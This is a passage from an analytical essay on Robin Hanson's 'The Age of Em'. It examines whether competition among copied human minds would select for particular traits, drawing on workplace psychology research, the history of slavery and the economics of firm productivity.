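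Alexander concludes that employers would leave emulations "lobotomized and drugged", no more likely to fall in love than a car is to eat hay. He sees this as a step towards an "ascended economy", an idea he takes from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. In his example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with business software. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders, and its customers are trucks carrying raw materials to other companies like itself. In a follow-up essay, *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander reduces this to a loop in which one firm turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. He called the essay obviously speculative and said that forecasting anything so complex might be impossible.

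The claim about an ascended economy goes much further than the one about tweaks. Employers have a reason to tweak their workers as long as somebody wants the output, and the buyers could be ordinary people with ordinary tastes. An ascended economy requires the owners and customers to disappear as well. Hanson expects biological humans to grow wealthier in absolute terms, and they would presumably keep buying things. One can therefore accept most of what Alexander says about workers without believing that the whole economy becomes pointless.

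In *Alexander on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks produce more, and this doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind neglects the immediate task but may notice a hidden problem or opportunity. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who cultivate relationships, and love and sex help maintain those relationships. All these habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects early emulation firms to repair and repurpose them instead of stripping them out. He gives the example of Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays. Hanson doubts that drugs to make Alexander forget sex and daydream less would raise his output much.

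In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson's book puts mental fatigue at about 0.1% of performance per minute, with recovery at 1% per minute of rest. A worker who is 6% below peak after an hour therefore needs about six minutes off. But the owner of a copy that runs for only an hour can end it and start a fresh one instead of giving it a break. Hanson expects such copies to do most of the work, so his argument about breaks applies mainly to the minority that run longer. Competition might not preserve office politics either. Politics helps one worker get ahead of another, but an investor choosing which whole team to copy might prefer a team that wastes no time on it.

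A manager, researcher or salesperson probably needs a mind that wanders and makes friends, but somebody answering a help line may not. A reader commenting on Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* (2017) imagined a help-line emulation that recognises a caller's anger but cannot take offence, so people could swear at it all day. Another reader, replying to Hanson under his answer to Alexander, noted that a company has no reason to refuse an emulation that does the same work with 10% less processing power. Even if a trait is useful, as Hanson argues, competition could remove it from jobs where it costs more to run than it earns.

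The outcome also depends on how powerful the tweaks are. Alexander assumes that engineers could keep a stimulant's focusing effect and discard the rest. If brains are as tangled as Hanson believes, stopping the mind from wandering could also damage its ability to notice mistakes. *Variations*, a chapter of Hanson's book, predicts a burst of new tweaks at first, then slow growth that perhaps adds little value. But in Hanson's account of falling wages, 1,000 useful tweaks are already available. If each raised output by just 0.1% and the gains multiplied, a mind with all of them would be 2.7 times as productive as one without. Tweaks may well interfere with each other, so the real figure could be far lower, but a "limited set" can still change a mind a great deal.

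Hanson partly concedes this point too. In his book's chapter on minds, he writes that emulations are unlikely to lose major human capacities completely, and more likely to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting. An emulation could then still be able to fall in love but almost never want to. Alexander's cogs have lost more than that, but Hanson's concession matters because a forecast of character and values is largely a forecast of inclinations.

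### How long selection runs

Hanson's defence against Alexander covers only the early emulation era, and he says he can offer no long-term assurances. In another post, *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, he expects emulations to look for useful ways to take apart and modify brain emulations, and to have more success than humans would have had. He thinks human-like design would last longer if emulations arrived before other human-level software, but he doesn't claim it would last indefinitely.

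So Hanson and Bostrom could both be right, about different periods. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, found that the ease of modifying minds has a major effect on how quickly digital minds could exploit their advantages over people. If modification is easy, Hanson's era may be very short. His typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so even one or two calendar years would give a very large number of exceptionally able minds one or two thousand subjective years to study how they work. Hanson's forecast requires them to make little practical progress in that time, which is a demanding assumption even if brains are as complicated as he says.

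The length of an era also limits how much selection can accomplish. If a lineage reinvests its earnings once a day, a two-year era allows 730 rounds. By the earlier table, that is almost enough for two successive takeovers by variants with a 5% advantage, but a variant with a 1% advantage would still be rare when the era ended. Short eras therefore favour Hanson's view, because small improvements that each remove one human trait wouldn't have time to spread. But this holds only if an improvement has to spread through the growth of lineages that have it. If owners can install a tweak in every mind they already run, as Alexander imagines, it could reach most of the population almost at once.

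Hanson has also questioned whether human-like minds must lose in the end. *Can Human-Like Software Win?* reports two informal polls of his Twitter followers about software in the distant future. Only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds people write now, once both ran on the same hardware. Those who expected it to lose were mostly thinking of kinds that nobody has invented yet, which Hanson takes to mean that they have no specific reason to think human-like minds are at a disadvantage. He may be right, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require a specific reason. If the range of possible minds is very large, the best of them is unlikely to be the one we started with. Hanson ends the post by agreeing that our descendants are "likely to change a lot".

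### What competition determines

Competition can only pick among the minds that are available. If F is the set of minds that people can build and run at a given time, then for each job the deduction is

predicted mind = the member of F with the highest output per dollar

Hanson, Alexander, Bostrom and Shulman apply the same rule but get different answers because they apply it to different sets, F. Hanson's F contains scanned humans with limited tweaks. Alexander's contains the same humans with much stronger tweaks, and Bostrom's contains any workable arrangement of parts from many brains. Shulman starts with much the same individuals as Hanson but compares groups, including groups that training has made more loyal.

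Adding members to F can leave Hanson's worker on top or put a new member there, but it can't make a mind that his worker already beats come out on top. So uncertainty about what engineers will be able to do can only weaken his forecast. If modules, superorganisms and strong tweaks each had an independent one-in-three chance of beating the ordinary human worker, his worker would have about a 30% chance of remaining typical. With the same individual odds, the true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because all three depend partly on how easy it is to alter minds and so would tend to succeed or fail together.

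If copying is cheap and entry is free, some conclusions hold for any F. Pay stays close to running costs, and a trait that costs money and earns nothing becomes rare if selection has enough time. Competition alone doesn't determine whether the typical worker is one person or part of a group, whether it has friends, or whether it is conscious. Caplan complains at Econlib that Hanson's whole analysis tacitly assumes emulations are "just as human as you or me". That assumption limits F to people who already exist, so the forecast becomes a question of which of them are most productive.

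## What data on present-day workers can show

Hanson uses published studies in two ways to work out which people are most productive. Often he takes a finding about humans in general and assumes it will hold for a copied brain. For the trait list, he takes a difference between more and less productive workers and assumes competition will multiply the productive kind.

Brand loyalty is a small example of the first. In a passage of the book quoted in *Hanson's Predictions*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It, Hanson cites research showing that people stay loyal to brands for surprisingly long periods, and says this "weakly suggests" that emulations will too. He then lowers his estimate to account for emulations' circumstances. Copies of one person would probably shop collectively, which would make them better informed, and better-informed shoppers care less about brands.

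This kind of transfer works if the emulation is accurate and its circumstances are similar enough to ours. Predictions based on selection also require the trait to correlate with productivity strongly enough that choosing people for productivity selects for the trait too, and this correlation must hold in a labour market full of copies.

### Fatigue and breaks

Hanson concludes that breaks should take up about a tenth of the working day because, by his figures, workers lose 0.1% of their mental performance per minute of work and regain 1% per minute of rest. The book cites *Momentary Work Recovery* (Trougakos and Hideg, 2009), a review of research and theory on breaks during the day, and *Dynamics of Working Hours in Construction* (Alvanchi, Lee and AbouRizk, 2012), which uses a computer model to study how working hours affect building projects. Neither directly measures how fast a lawyer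 or a programmer tires, so the rates are much less certain than they look.

Still, they imply that a worker who rests for a minute loses about a minute of output but does about 1% better in every later minute, which makes up for the loss after roughly an hour and a half of further work. Over an eight-hour day, someone who worked straight through would end at 52% of peak performance and average 76%, whereas someone who rested for six minutes after every hour would average 88%, even counting the rest as lost time.

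It is harder to support Hanson's claim on Overcoming Bias that breaks raise productivity whatever the worker's motivation. One study of harvest workers, which Texas McCombs describes in *Breaking Good*, compared four kinds of interruption. Scheduled lunch breaks, moving between fields and helping to fix machinery all lowered productivity. Only unplanned pauses, such as waiting for a new trailer, made people work faster afterwards. The researchers attribute this to the pauses resting the body without distracting the mind.

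Office studies often don't measure output. In research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How to Give Workers a (Better) Break*, 95 university administrators rated their energy, concentration and motivation in a short survey after each break. These ratings show how the administrators felt, but they can't show that breaks work independently of motivation, because the survey counts motivation as part of recovery.

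The economists Schubert and Wang suggest that workers who don't know how much rest helps them may work too much. Their evidence includes an experiment by Bessone and colleagues (2021), in which short naps at work made data-entry workers in India more productive but reduced their working time. An employer of emulations would have to count both effects, since a resting mind still takes up hardware.

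Other data correlate workers' habits with their productivity. In 2014, the software company DeskTime found that its most efficient users worked for 52 minutes and then rested for 17. *Does the 52-17 rule really hold up?* (Gifford, 2024) reports that people still recommend this ratio. Ten years after the original finding, DeskTime's figure was 75 minutes of work and 33 of rest, according to TechRadar's *Some employers won't like this*, which also notes that the company's measure of productivity varies by role and is partly subjective. Human brains presumably didn't change much in those ten years, so the ratio more likely depends on who uses the software and how they work. Some people may also rest longer because they finish sooner.

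We can be fairly confident that an emulated brain would get tired and recover. The job would determine whether resting would be worthwhile and how long the brain should rest.

### The age of peak performance

Hanson's figure of 50 or more for the typical subjective age depends on when people do their best work, and research on mental ability alone doesn't identify a single peak age. Hartshorne and Germine (2015), whose work Trafton reported for MIT News, gave short online tests to nearly 50,000 people. Processing speed peaked at about 18 or 19 and short-term memory at about 25, but some abilities peaked around 40 and vocabulary decades later.

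A more recent study found a peak closer to Hanson's number. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski built an index that combines reasoning ability with personality and with measures such as emotional intelligence, financial literacy, moral reasoning and resistance to the sunk-cost fallacy (Healzer, *Fluid v. Crystalized Intelligence*). The index peaks in the late fifties to early sixties (Anderson 2025, *Late in middle age?*). But the researchers chose what to include and how to weight it, and an index with more weight on processing speed would peak earlier. They also didn't measure anyone's output at work.

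Both studies also measure the effects of experience and biological aging together. An emulation could gain experience without aging biologically, so its peak could come later than a human's, but we can't tell how much later from the human data. Hanson expects even an ageless emulation to become inflexible with experience and retire within a few subjective centuries.

However, only the figure of 50 in his prediction depends on data about ageing. The broader claim, that most workers will be near their best age for the job, follows from competition and cheap copying. An employer could save copies of a plumber at 30, 40, 50 and 60 and see which one fixes pipes best.

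### From a correlation to a character

Employers couldn't run the same test for conscientiousness unless they cared about conscientiousness itself. They would select people for their output, and this would also select for conscientiousness to the extent that the two are correlated among candidates, whether or not conscientiousness causes the output.

How far it comes along depends on the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things vary together. Suppose productivity and some trait both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with a correlation of *r*. Then for people who are *z* standard deviations above average in productivity,

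average trait level = *r* × *z* standard deviations above the mean

People in the top millionth for productivity average about 4.95 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2 between conscientiousness and productivity, they average only about one standard deviation above the mean in conscientiousness, a level that about one person in six reaches. With a correlation of 0.5, they would average about two and a half standard deviations above the mean, a level that only about one person in 150 reaches.

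Real correlations for personality are mostly at or below the lower figure. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of research on how well tests predict job performance, usually measured by supervisors' ratings. Employers tend to hire people with high scores, which narrows the range of scores among employees and makes a test look less predictive than it is. Sackett and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had often overcorrected for this. Their new estimate for cognitive ability was 0.31, down from the 0.51 that psychologists had quoted for years. The right-hand columns below apply the formula to the new estimates.

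| Trait | Correlation with job performance | Average of the top one in a million (standard deviations above the mean) | Share of that elite who are below the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.31 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.19 | 0.9 | 17% |
| Extraversion | 0.10 | 0.5 | 31% |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.5 | 31% |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Openness | 0.05 | 0.2 | 40% |

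Hanson says emulations will "tend to" have these traits. The table supports the direction of these tendencies, but not the composite portrait of a worker who has all the traits at once. If the traits varied independently, only about a quarter of the elite would be above average on all of the first five. Because so few lineages would do most of the work, the typical worker could easily be disagreeable.

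Researchers still dispute the figures. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argued that Sackett and colleagues went too far in dropping the old corrections. But in a 2024 analysis of studies from this century, Sackett and other colleagues put the correlation for cognitive ability even lower, at 0.22. Questionnaires that ask how people behave at work, instead of in general, raise the estimate for conscientiousness to about 0.25. Wilmot and Ones (2019), in *A Century of Research on Conscientiousness at Work*, found that conscientiousness matters less in complex jobs, and Hanson expects most emulations' jobs to be complex.

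The table probably understates the shift for ability, because these studies mostly compare people within the same job, and engineers, for example, have already passed a lot of exams. Ability and productivity would be more closely related across the whole population.

Another weakness is that most of the studies rely on supervisors' opinions, and supervisors may simply like agreeable people. *Do Nice Guys—and Gals—Really Finish Last?* (Judge, Livingston and Hurst, 2012) looked at income instead and found that agreeable people earned less, especially men. This might mean that they produce less or that they don't push for raises. Only lower output would concern an owner choosing minds to copy.

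### Would the correlations survive?

The formula assumes that the relationship stays the same out to almost five standard deviations, which no study of ordinary workers can check, because a sample of a thousand people contains only one or two who are even three standard deviations above average. For ability, at least, the pattern seems to continue far above the average. Researchers who followed children scoring in the top 1% on maths tests found that the highest scorers within that group later earned more doctorates and patents than the rest.

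Evidence about personality is more mixed. Le and colleagues (2011), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, found that the benefits of conscientiousness and emotional stability flatten or reverse at high levels of these traits, whereas Walmsley, Sackett and Nichols (2018) found few such effects in larger samples. This may not weaken Hanson's argument much, because with correlations this small, the elite's personalities would be well within the range psychologists have studied, even though its productivity would not.

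Worker output may also not follow a normal distribution. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, studied more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes and found that a small elite accounts for a large share of the output. Some of them succeeded partly through luck or an early break. An owner who could rerun copies would find out who was lucky, so the people worth copying may not be those who are famous now.

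A deeper problem is that a regularity observed under one set of rules may not hold under another, because people adapt to the rules. In the past, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which tempted governments to accept more inflation in return for more jobs. Robert Lucas (1976) pointed out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that if a government tried this, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and the relationship would disappear. Lucas advised basing predictions on things that don't change with policy, such as people's tastes and the available technology.

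Early rising shows how the Lucas critique applies to emulations. If early risers do better at work today, it may be because offices open at nine. An emulation's owner can save it at the hour when it is most alert, which for a night owl might be 11 p.m., and start every copy from that state. Early risers would then lose their advantage, even though no one's brain had changed.

Marriage is a less clear case. Married men earn more than single men, perhaps because reliable men are more likely to marry, because their wives do more of the housework, or because employers favour married men. Only the first reason would clearly still apply to emulations, who have little housework. A spouse also needs hardware, so a married worker costs an employer roughly twice as much to run unless the spouse works too. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, so both spouses might often work.

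This objection applies much less to mental fatigue, because fatigue comes mostly from the brain, which Hanson assumes nobody can redesign. As a rough rule, his forecasts about how an emulation would function should transfer better than his forecasts about which life choices correlate with success.

Some of the findings may not even be true of humans. Much research on self-control and work breaks drew on the theory that willpower is a limited resource that people use up. Hagger and colleagues (2016) had 23 laboratories repeat a standard test of the theory on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. This result counts against one popular explanation of why people need breaks.

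Personality research has held up better. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Soto (2019) tried to reproduce 78 published findings and succeeded with 87%, although the effects were typically about three quarters of their original size. Two predictions can still amount to one, even if the research behind both replicates. In *Much Ado About Grit*, Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017) estimated the correlation between grit and conscientiousness at 0.84, so Hanson gains little by listing both.

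Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad factors, but Gurven and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, failed to find them among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian lowlands. Two factors, roughly sociability and industriousness, fitted better. This matters less at first, since the people scanned would probably come from the rich, educated societies that psychologists study most. But Hanson also expects emulations to drift towards the values of poor farmers, which would make his data on office workers less useful as the drift continues.

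### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan thinks Hanson bases his analogies on the wrong people. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, also on Bet On It, he notes that Hanson argues by analogy with typical humans while saying that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample. He asks why employers wouldn't pick the most robot-like people available, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If they did, he argues, most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

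Hanson infers from the rarity of physical pain in modern workplaces that pain doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan also objects to this inference, arguing that employers don't use pain because their workers would quit. This is a good statistical point as well as an economic one, because data on workers who are all free to leave can't show how people would perform if they weren't.

Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that workers have varied a great deal in how long they work and how much they submit to a boss, yet we still understand past workers by analogy with ourselves. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Hanson thinks the analogy would also hold for emulations, even if they were somewhat more submissive and hard-working than we are. He thinks the best comparison is with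 the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody gets good work out of them by threatening torture.

In a reply to Hanson, Caplan said he thought torture would make exactly those people more productive if they couldn't quit. His example was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked in fear of execution and quickly built a bomb. He agreed that labour in Soviet and Nazi camps was usually unproductive, but said this was because the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

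The Soviet bomb shows at most that frightened scientists can do brilliant work, which is weak evidence for such a general claim. The scientists also received money, housing and honours, and spies had given them the American design. American scientists, who were free to resign, had built the original in about three years.

Caplan later set out his full argument at Econlib. He argued that most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not regard emulations as human. Humans would decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know how much each one can do. Copying would solve that, because an owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and punish any later copy that did less. The emulations would not rebel, because their owners would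 have bred them for docility, like farm animals. Caplan concluded that a large majority would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He doubts they would be conscious, so he considers this a fine outcome.

Caplan argues that threats are less useful when owners don't know what each slave can do. An owner who executed every slave below the 90th percentile would have to kill 90% of them, and one who set quotas without knowing what people could do would punish many of them for missing quotas they couldn't meet. He thinks this is why owners in the past also offered rewards.

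But the few dozen test copies would know what the test was for. If they did their best, every later copy would have to meet the same standard, so they would have a reason to hold back. Soviet factory managers held back when planners raised the next year's target after a good year. Copies of one mind might hold back by the same amount without discussing it, and then comparing them would reveal nothing. The test would work on people so docile that they always do their best, but the owner wouldn't need the threats to make such people work.

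McCluskey raised a different difficulty in a comment on Caplan's post. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience about three years between daily checks by a human owner. He compared this to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of earlier centuries. Owners could use fast emulations as overseers, but McCluskey expects emulated managers to feel empathy for their workers, as human managers do.

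The two economists also disagree about why slavery is rare now. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tried to state Caplan's position, that sympathy restrains people far more than economists usually think. Caplan mostly accepted this summary in *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, and added that he expects people to treat emulations worse than animals and more like characters in a video game. Hanson thinks slavery is rare mainly because coercion works poorly for complex tasks. In *Caplan Debate Status*, also on Overcoming Bias, he points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or murder victims.

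### What the history of slavery shows

Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, summarises the economics of slavery and distinguishes several ways of owning a person. Under full control, the owner directs every action and enforces obedience with pain, as on a galley or in a cotton field. Under mixed control, which was more common in households and skilled trades, slaves decide many details for themselves, rarely suffer pain and keep part of what they earn. Under debt, they choose their own work and home but owe their owner a payment. Under ransom, slaves or their associates buy the rights back. Hanson concludes that full control suits only simple jobs and that for most emulations "debt should be good enough".

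Economic historians broadly support the distinction between kinds of work. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argued that pain gets effort out of people but makes them anxious and resentful, which spoils work that needs care. Owners therefore drove gangs in the fields and offered rewards to craftsmen. Caplan argues instead that owners treated artisans better because they couldn't tell how much artisans were capable of. The historical pattern fits both explanations, because careful work is also hard to measure. The two predict different treatment only for skilled work that owners can measure perfectly. Caplan has this case in mind, but history offers few examples of it.

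Hanson's review also contained mistakes. The economic historian Bradley Hansen listed several in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016):

- Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South. They were at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina.
- He gave the share of slave babies with white fathers as 1–2%. In interviews with former slaves by African-American interviewers, about 10% said that their father was white, and the true figure is unknown.
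- He treated indentured servitude as temporary slavery, an equation that Hansen says no historian he knows of would make.
- He suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why owners didn't turn slavery into debt. Historians have found well-developed credit markets that helped people buy slaves.

The first correction weakens Hanson's argument the most. Slaves were the majority in South Carolina, and in 1789 they made up close to nine in ten people in the French sugar colony of Saint-Domingue. Hanson had argued that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and that ancient societies never came close to enslaving everyone. But slavery could become the normal condition of workers where the work suited it and the law allowed it.

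The point about credit is less decisive. Lenders financed planters who were buying slaves, but they might not have lent to a slave who wanted to buy himself, and slaves generally couldn't make enforceable contracts. If credit wasn't the obstacle, Hanson is left with his other explanation, that full control was more productive on plantations. According to a survey at Econlib, the debate that Conrad and Meyer began in 1958 firmly established that slavery was profitable for the average owner. Whether slave farms were also more efficient than free ones is still controversial, and in either case they mostly grew crops, with work that an overseer could easily watch.

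Hanson's better argument is that near-subsistence wages leave little profit in owning workers. It follows the reasoning of Evsey Domar (1970), who proposed in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* that slavery pays when labour is scarce, because a free worker then costs much more than food and shelter. At the invented prices used earlier, an emulation costs $2.00 an hour to run and a free one earns $2.02. Enslaving it would save two cents an hour, and even a 1% drop in output from coercion would cancel that saving.

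This applies only once wages have fallen. At the start, when an emulated engineer still earns $50 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, an owner who pays only the running cost keeps $48. The temptation to enslave emulations is therefore greatest in the early years, when governments would be writing the laws. Hanson admits that if slavery were legal and a single productive emulation became a slave, its copies could fill every job where slavery was worthwhile.

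Even if emulations were never enslaved, Caplan could be right about docility. An emulation that owns itself, pays its rent and never asks for anything might outcompete one that argues with its boss. Hanson looked for data on slaves and docility and found none, but he did find that in the five-factor framework passive people tend to be more agreeable, more neurotic and less open. Of these traits, only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs, and the table above shows that the link is weak. He adds that docility would be a top priority only if rebellion were frequent and expensive, which would be a reason to use free workers instead.

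Slave prices provide some of the evidence he was looking for. Hanson notes that buyers paid more for slaves with craft skills and for those whose seller guaranteed that they wouldn't run away. Jenny Bourne Wahl's survey *Slavery in the United States*, which Hanson recommends, also reports that runaways, thieves and others whom owners considered troublesome sold at a discount. So owners paid for docility, as Caplan says, but they also paid for skill, and nothing suggests they would have given up all of one to get more of the other.

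Hanson's few hundred most productive people aren't a fair sample either. Many of them competed for positions running companies or leading research groups, which selects for ambition and independence. Those traits are probably useful in a manager, but we learn less from this sample about emulated plumbers or bookkeepers, whose employers have no use for ambition. If some of the best plumbers are contented and obliging, those are the ones to copy a million times.

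Caplan and Hanson debated at the Soho Forum in October 2016, where breeding for docility came up again, judging by a reader's comment at Econlib (2016). Earlier that year, Caplan had written in another Econlib post (2016) that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated and that there is "absolutely no simple standard academic theory of that". He is right, but his own prediction that owners would choose the docile has no such theory behind it either.

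## Whether competition would reach its equilibrium

Even if Hanson is right about which people are most productive, their copies still have to become common before something else changes. It is much easier to show that competition pushes toward an outcome than that it reaches it, and Hanson claims both. In a page of his book that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson expects the emulation economy to be better than ours at "more aggressively and more easily replacing" inefficient things and arrangements. Caplan, who disputes much of the book, says this seems reasonable.

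The wage forecast could hold even if competition stopped short of equilibrium. Hanson predicts only that almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of hardware costs, once there are 1,000 scanned humans competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks. For the emulated engineers in the earlier example, who cost $2 an hour to run, that allows a wage of $8. On the same assumptions, bringing the wage down to $8 takes about 300 times as many engineers, while bringing it down to $2 takes 22,000 times as many.

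But at $8 an hour, selection between similar minds has hardly begun. A copy that does 5% less work than the best earns $7.60, almost four times what it costs, so its owner can profit by running more of them. Even a copy that works at half speed makes a profit. If hardware ran short, owners would bid up its price and the slower copies would drop out sooner. But as long as spare hardware rents for $2, a copy that does 5% less work becomes unprofitable only when the wage is within a few per cent of the running cost. Hanson's wage forecast could therefore come true in an economy that still contained a very mixed population of minds.

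### A species out of equilibrium

Human fertility shows how far selection can lag behind changes in technology and society. Bostrom says human nature is in "an evolutionary disequilibrium", because couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. He thinks that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control. Some groups already behave as if this had happened. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average.

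Hanson writes in *Our Big Oops*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that small religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling every twenty years and would dominate the world in a few centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish, so at that rate they would reach eight billion in roughly 285 years, but they would have to keep their habits that whole time.

Bostrom expects emulations to take less time. Their numbers could double in days, so he thinks their incomes could fall to subsistence almost instantly.

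A reader commenting on another Caplan post at Econlib (2016) asked why emulations would want there to be as many emulations as possible. Their numbers could grow even if they didn't want that, because whoever owns a copy, or lends it the money for its hardware, gets a share of what it earns. Parents today don't collect their children's wages, so low human fertility is weak evidence against the wage forecast.

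It is better evidence about values, and Hanson has made this case himself. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), on Overcoming Bias, he called ours "the most consistently and consequentially deluded and unadaptive of any era ever". He meant that people act on false beliefs, and on values that don't help them survive or leave descendants. For example, they spend heavily on medicine that doesn't make them healthier. One of his explanations is that wealth protects us from the consequences of our mistakes. Another is that knowledge has grown so fast that anything seems possible, so people hesitate to call any belief a delusion.

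He expected adaptive behaviour to return eventually, but on an immense timescale. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000, and he puts the number of atoms in our galaxy at about 10^70. Income can't keep growing at that rate, so the fastest-growing groups must eventually outgrow the economy, unless strong central controls prevent it.

In *The Age of Em*, behaviour moves back towards adaptive habits within a year or two, while the economy grows far faster than ours. Hanson blamed rapid change for some of our own maladaptive behaviour, so he needs to explain why even faster change wouldn't make emulations behave maladaptively too. He partly answers this in a later post on Overcoming Bias, arguing that a typical emulation could fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy. At a thousand times human speed, an economy that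 doubled every month would double about every 83 subjective years, whereas ours doubles roughly every fifteen. The emulations would therefore experience slower change than we do, and because they would be poor, their mistakes would harm them more.

Fast thinking would give emulations time to change their minds, but it wouldn't by itself give the more productive emulations time to replace the others, because replacement depends on how fast they can get hardware.

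### Unproductive firms that stay in business

Firms face something closer to the competition Hanson has in mind. Productive firms tend to grow and unproductive ones to close, yet large differences in productivity remain. *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012) compares American factories within narrow industries, such as saw-blade manufacturing. With the same measured inputs, the factory at the 90th percentile of productivity typically produces almost twice as much as the one at the 10th percentile (1.92 times as much, on average, in Syverson's earlier research). Across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries, the average ratio was 3.27.

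If factories could copy themselves as emulations can, a gap like this wouldn't last long. Suppose an industry had only two kinds of factory, one 1.92 times as productive as the other, and both reinvested everything they earned. By the selection formula, the more productive kind would grow from a tenth of the industry to more than nine tenths in seven rounds.

An experiment in India suggests why badly run firms survive competition. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013, *Does Management Matter?*) gave free management consulting to a group of textile factories, whose productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The owners had mostly been unaware of the better practices or hadn't believed they would be profitable. Better-run firms hadn't driven out the rest, apparently because their owners had too little time to manage a larger business. An emulation firm wouldn't have this problem, because it could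 copy its best manager.

Some of the measured gap may also reflect better machines or more skilled workers not captured in the data. Some of it is also consistent with equilibrium, since a cement works with no rival nearby can stay inefficient for decades without anyone finding it profitable to open another. Syverson argues that the gap depends partly on how easily buyers can switch between producers, and finds smaller gaps where switching is easy. Buyers could switch very easily between emulations in virtual offices, so we should expect smaller gaps among emulations than among factories.

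The personality forecast would work only if the gaps between factories were much smaller. Most of the traits on Hanson's list correlate only weakly with job performance. If twofold differences between factories can persist in a market, competition there would hardly select for early rising.

### How many rounds fit into the era

The amount of selection possible in a year or two depends on how often a lineage can turn its earnings into more copies, even if the economy doubles every month or faster, as Hanson expects. The table follows a lineage that starts as one emulation in a million and earns 5% more than its rivals in each round.

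| Time between rounds | Rounds in two years | Share after two years | Time to reach half the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 24 | about 3 in a million | 24 years |
| One week | 104 | about 160 in a million | 5.4 years |
| One day | 730 | almost everyone | 9 months |
| One hour | 17,520 | almost everyone | 12 days |

With monthly rounds, the lineage's numbers relative to everyone else's only about triple before the era ends, but with daily rounds the lineage takes over well before then.

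A lineage that rents hardware and gets paid by the day can spend today's extra earnings on extra copies tomorrow. A lineage that has to buy its machines, and takes a month to earn back the price, gets about one round of reinvestment a month. Hanson expects fast growth to make equipment less durable and single-use products more attractive, which would shorten the rounds. The short-lived copies that perform most of the labor in his forecast would also shorten them, because when one ends, its owner can use the hardware for a different mind.

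Other jobs would turn over much more slowly. If engineers have trained together for a long career, their employer is unlikely to break up the team halfway through just because another team might be 5% better. At a thousand times human speed, a career lasting a subjective century takes about 37 days, so only ten or twenty such careers fit into the era. Selection would then have far more rounds to shape help-line operators than engineers or senior managers. This is awkward for Hanson, because the present-day elite he uses as his best comparison mostly do jobs that turn over slowly.

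Outside investors could speed up the approach to equilibrium. When the economy doubles in a month, its hardware doubles too. If investors put all the new hardware into the best lineage, the other lineages' combined share would halve every month without anyone losing a job, and would fall below 1% after seven months. This is the most favourable case for Hanson, and it is plausible where investors can quickly find out who is best. Suppose the daily output of individual copies varies with a standard deviation of 20%. Running about 300 copies of each of two minds for one day would usually reveal a 5% difference between them. But if it takes a month to judge a piece of work, investors would see only one or two dozen rounds of results before the era ended.

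Caplan rejects the growth forecast. In the Econlib exchange, he says one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance that emulations would lead the economy to double every month. He argues that zoning, natural resources and location would all slow growth, and that faster change runs into more bottlenecks. Hanson replies that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that his book is mainly about what happens after people overcome the obstacles.

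If Caplan is right about growth, selection might have more time. In his post on the era's length, Hanson measures it in doublings and estimates that after emulations arrive, the economy would double at least ten times, and perhaps twenty, before ordinary software reached human level. If each doubling took a year instead of a month, ten doublings would allow 120 monthly rounds, enough to multiply the odds of a lineage with a 5% advantage by about 350.

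However, the estimate of ten doublings has not held up well. Hanson based it on his judgement that ordinary AI research, at past rates, would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. A reader has since commented on Overcoming Bias that the post has "aged badly", and the recent pace of AI supports that view. If other software can already do most jobs when emulations arrive, employers may never copy human minds on a large scale, and selection among emulations would barely start.

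### Institutions that nobody can replace alone

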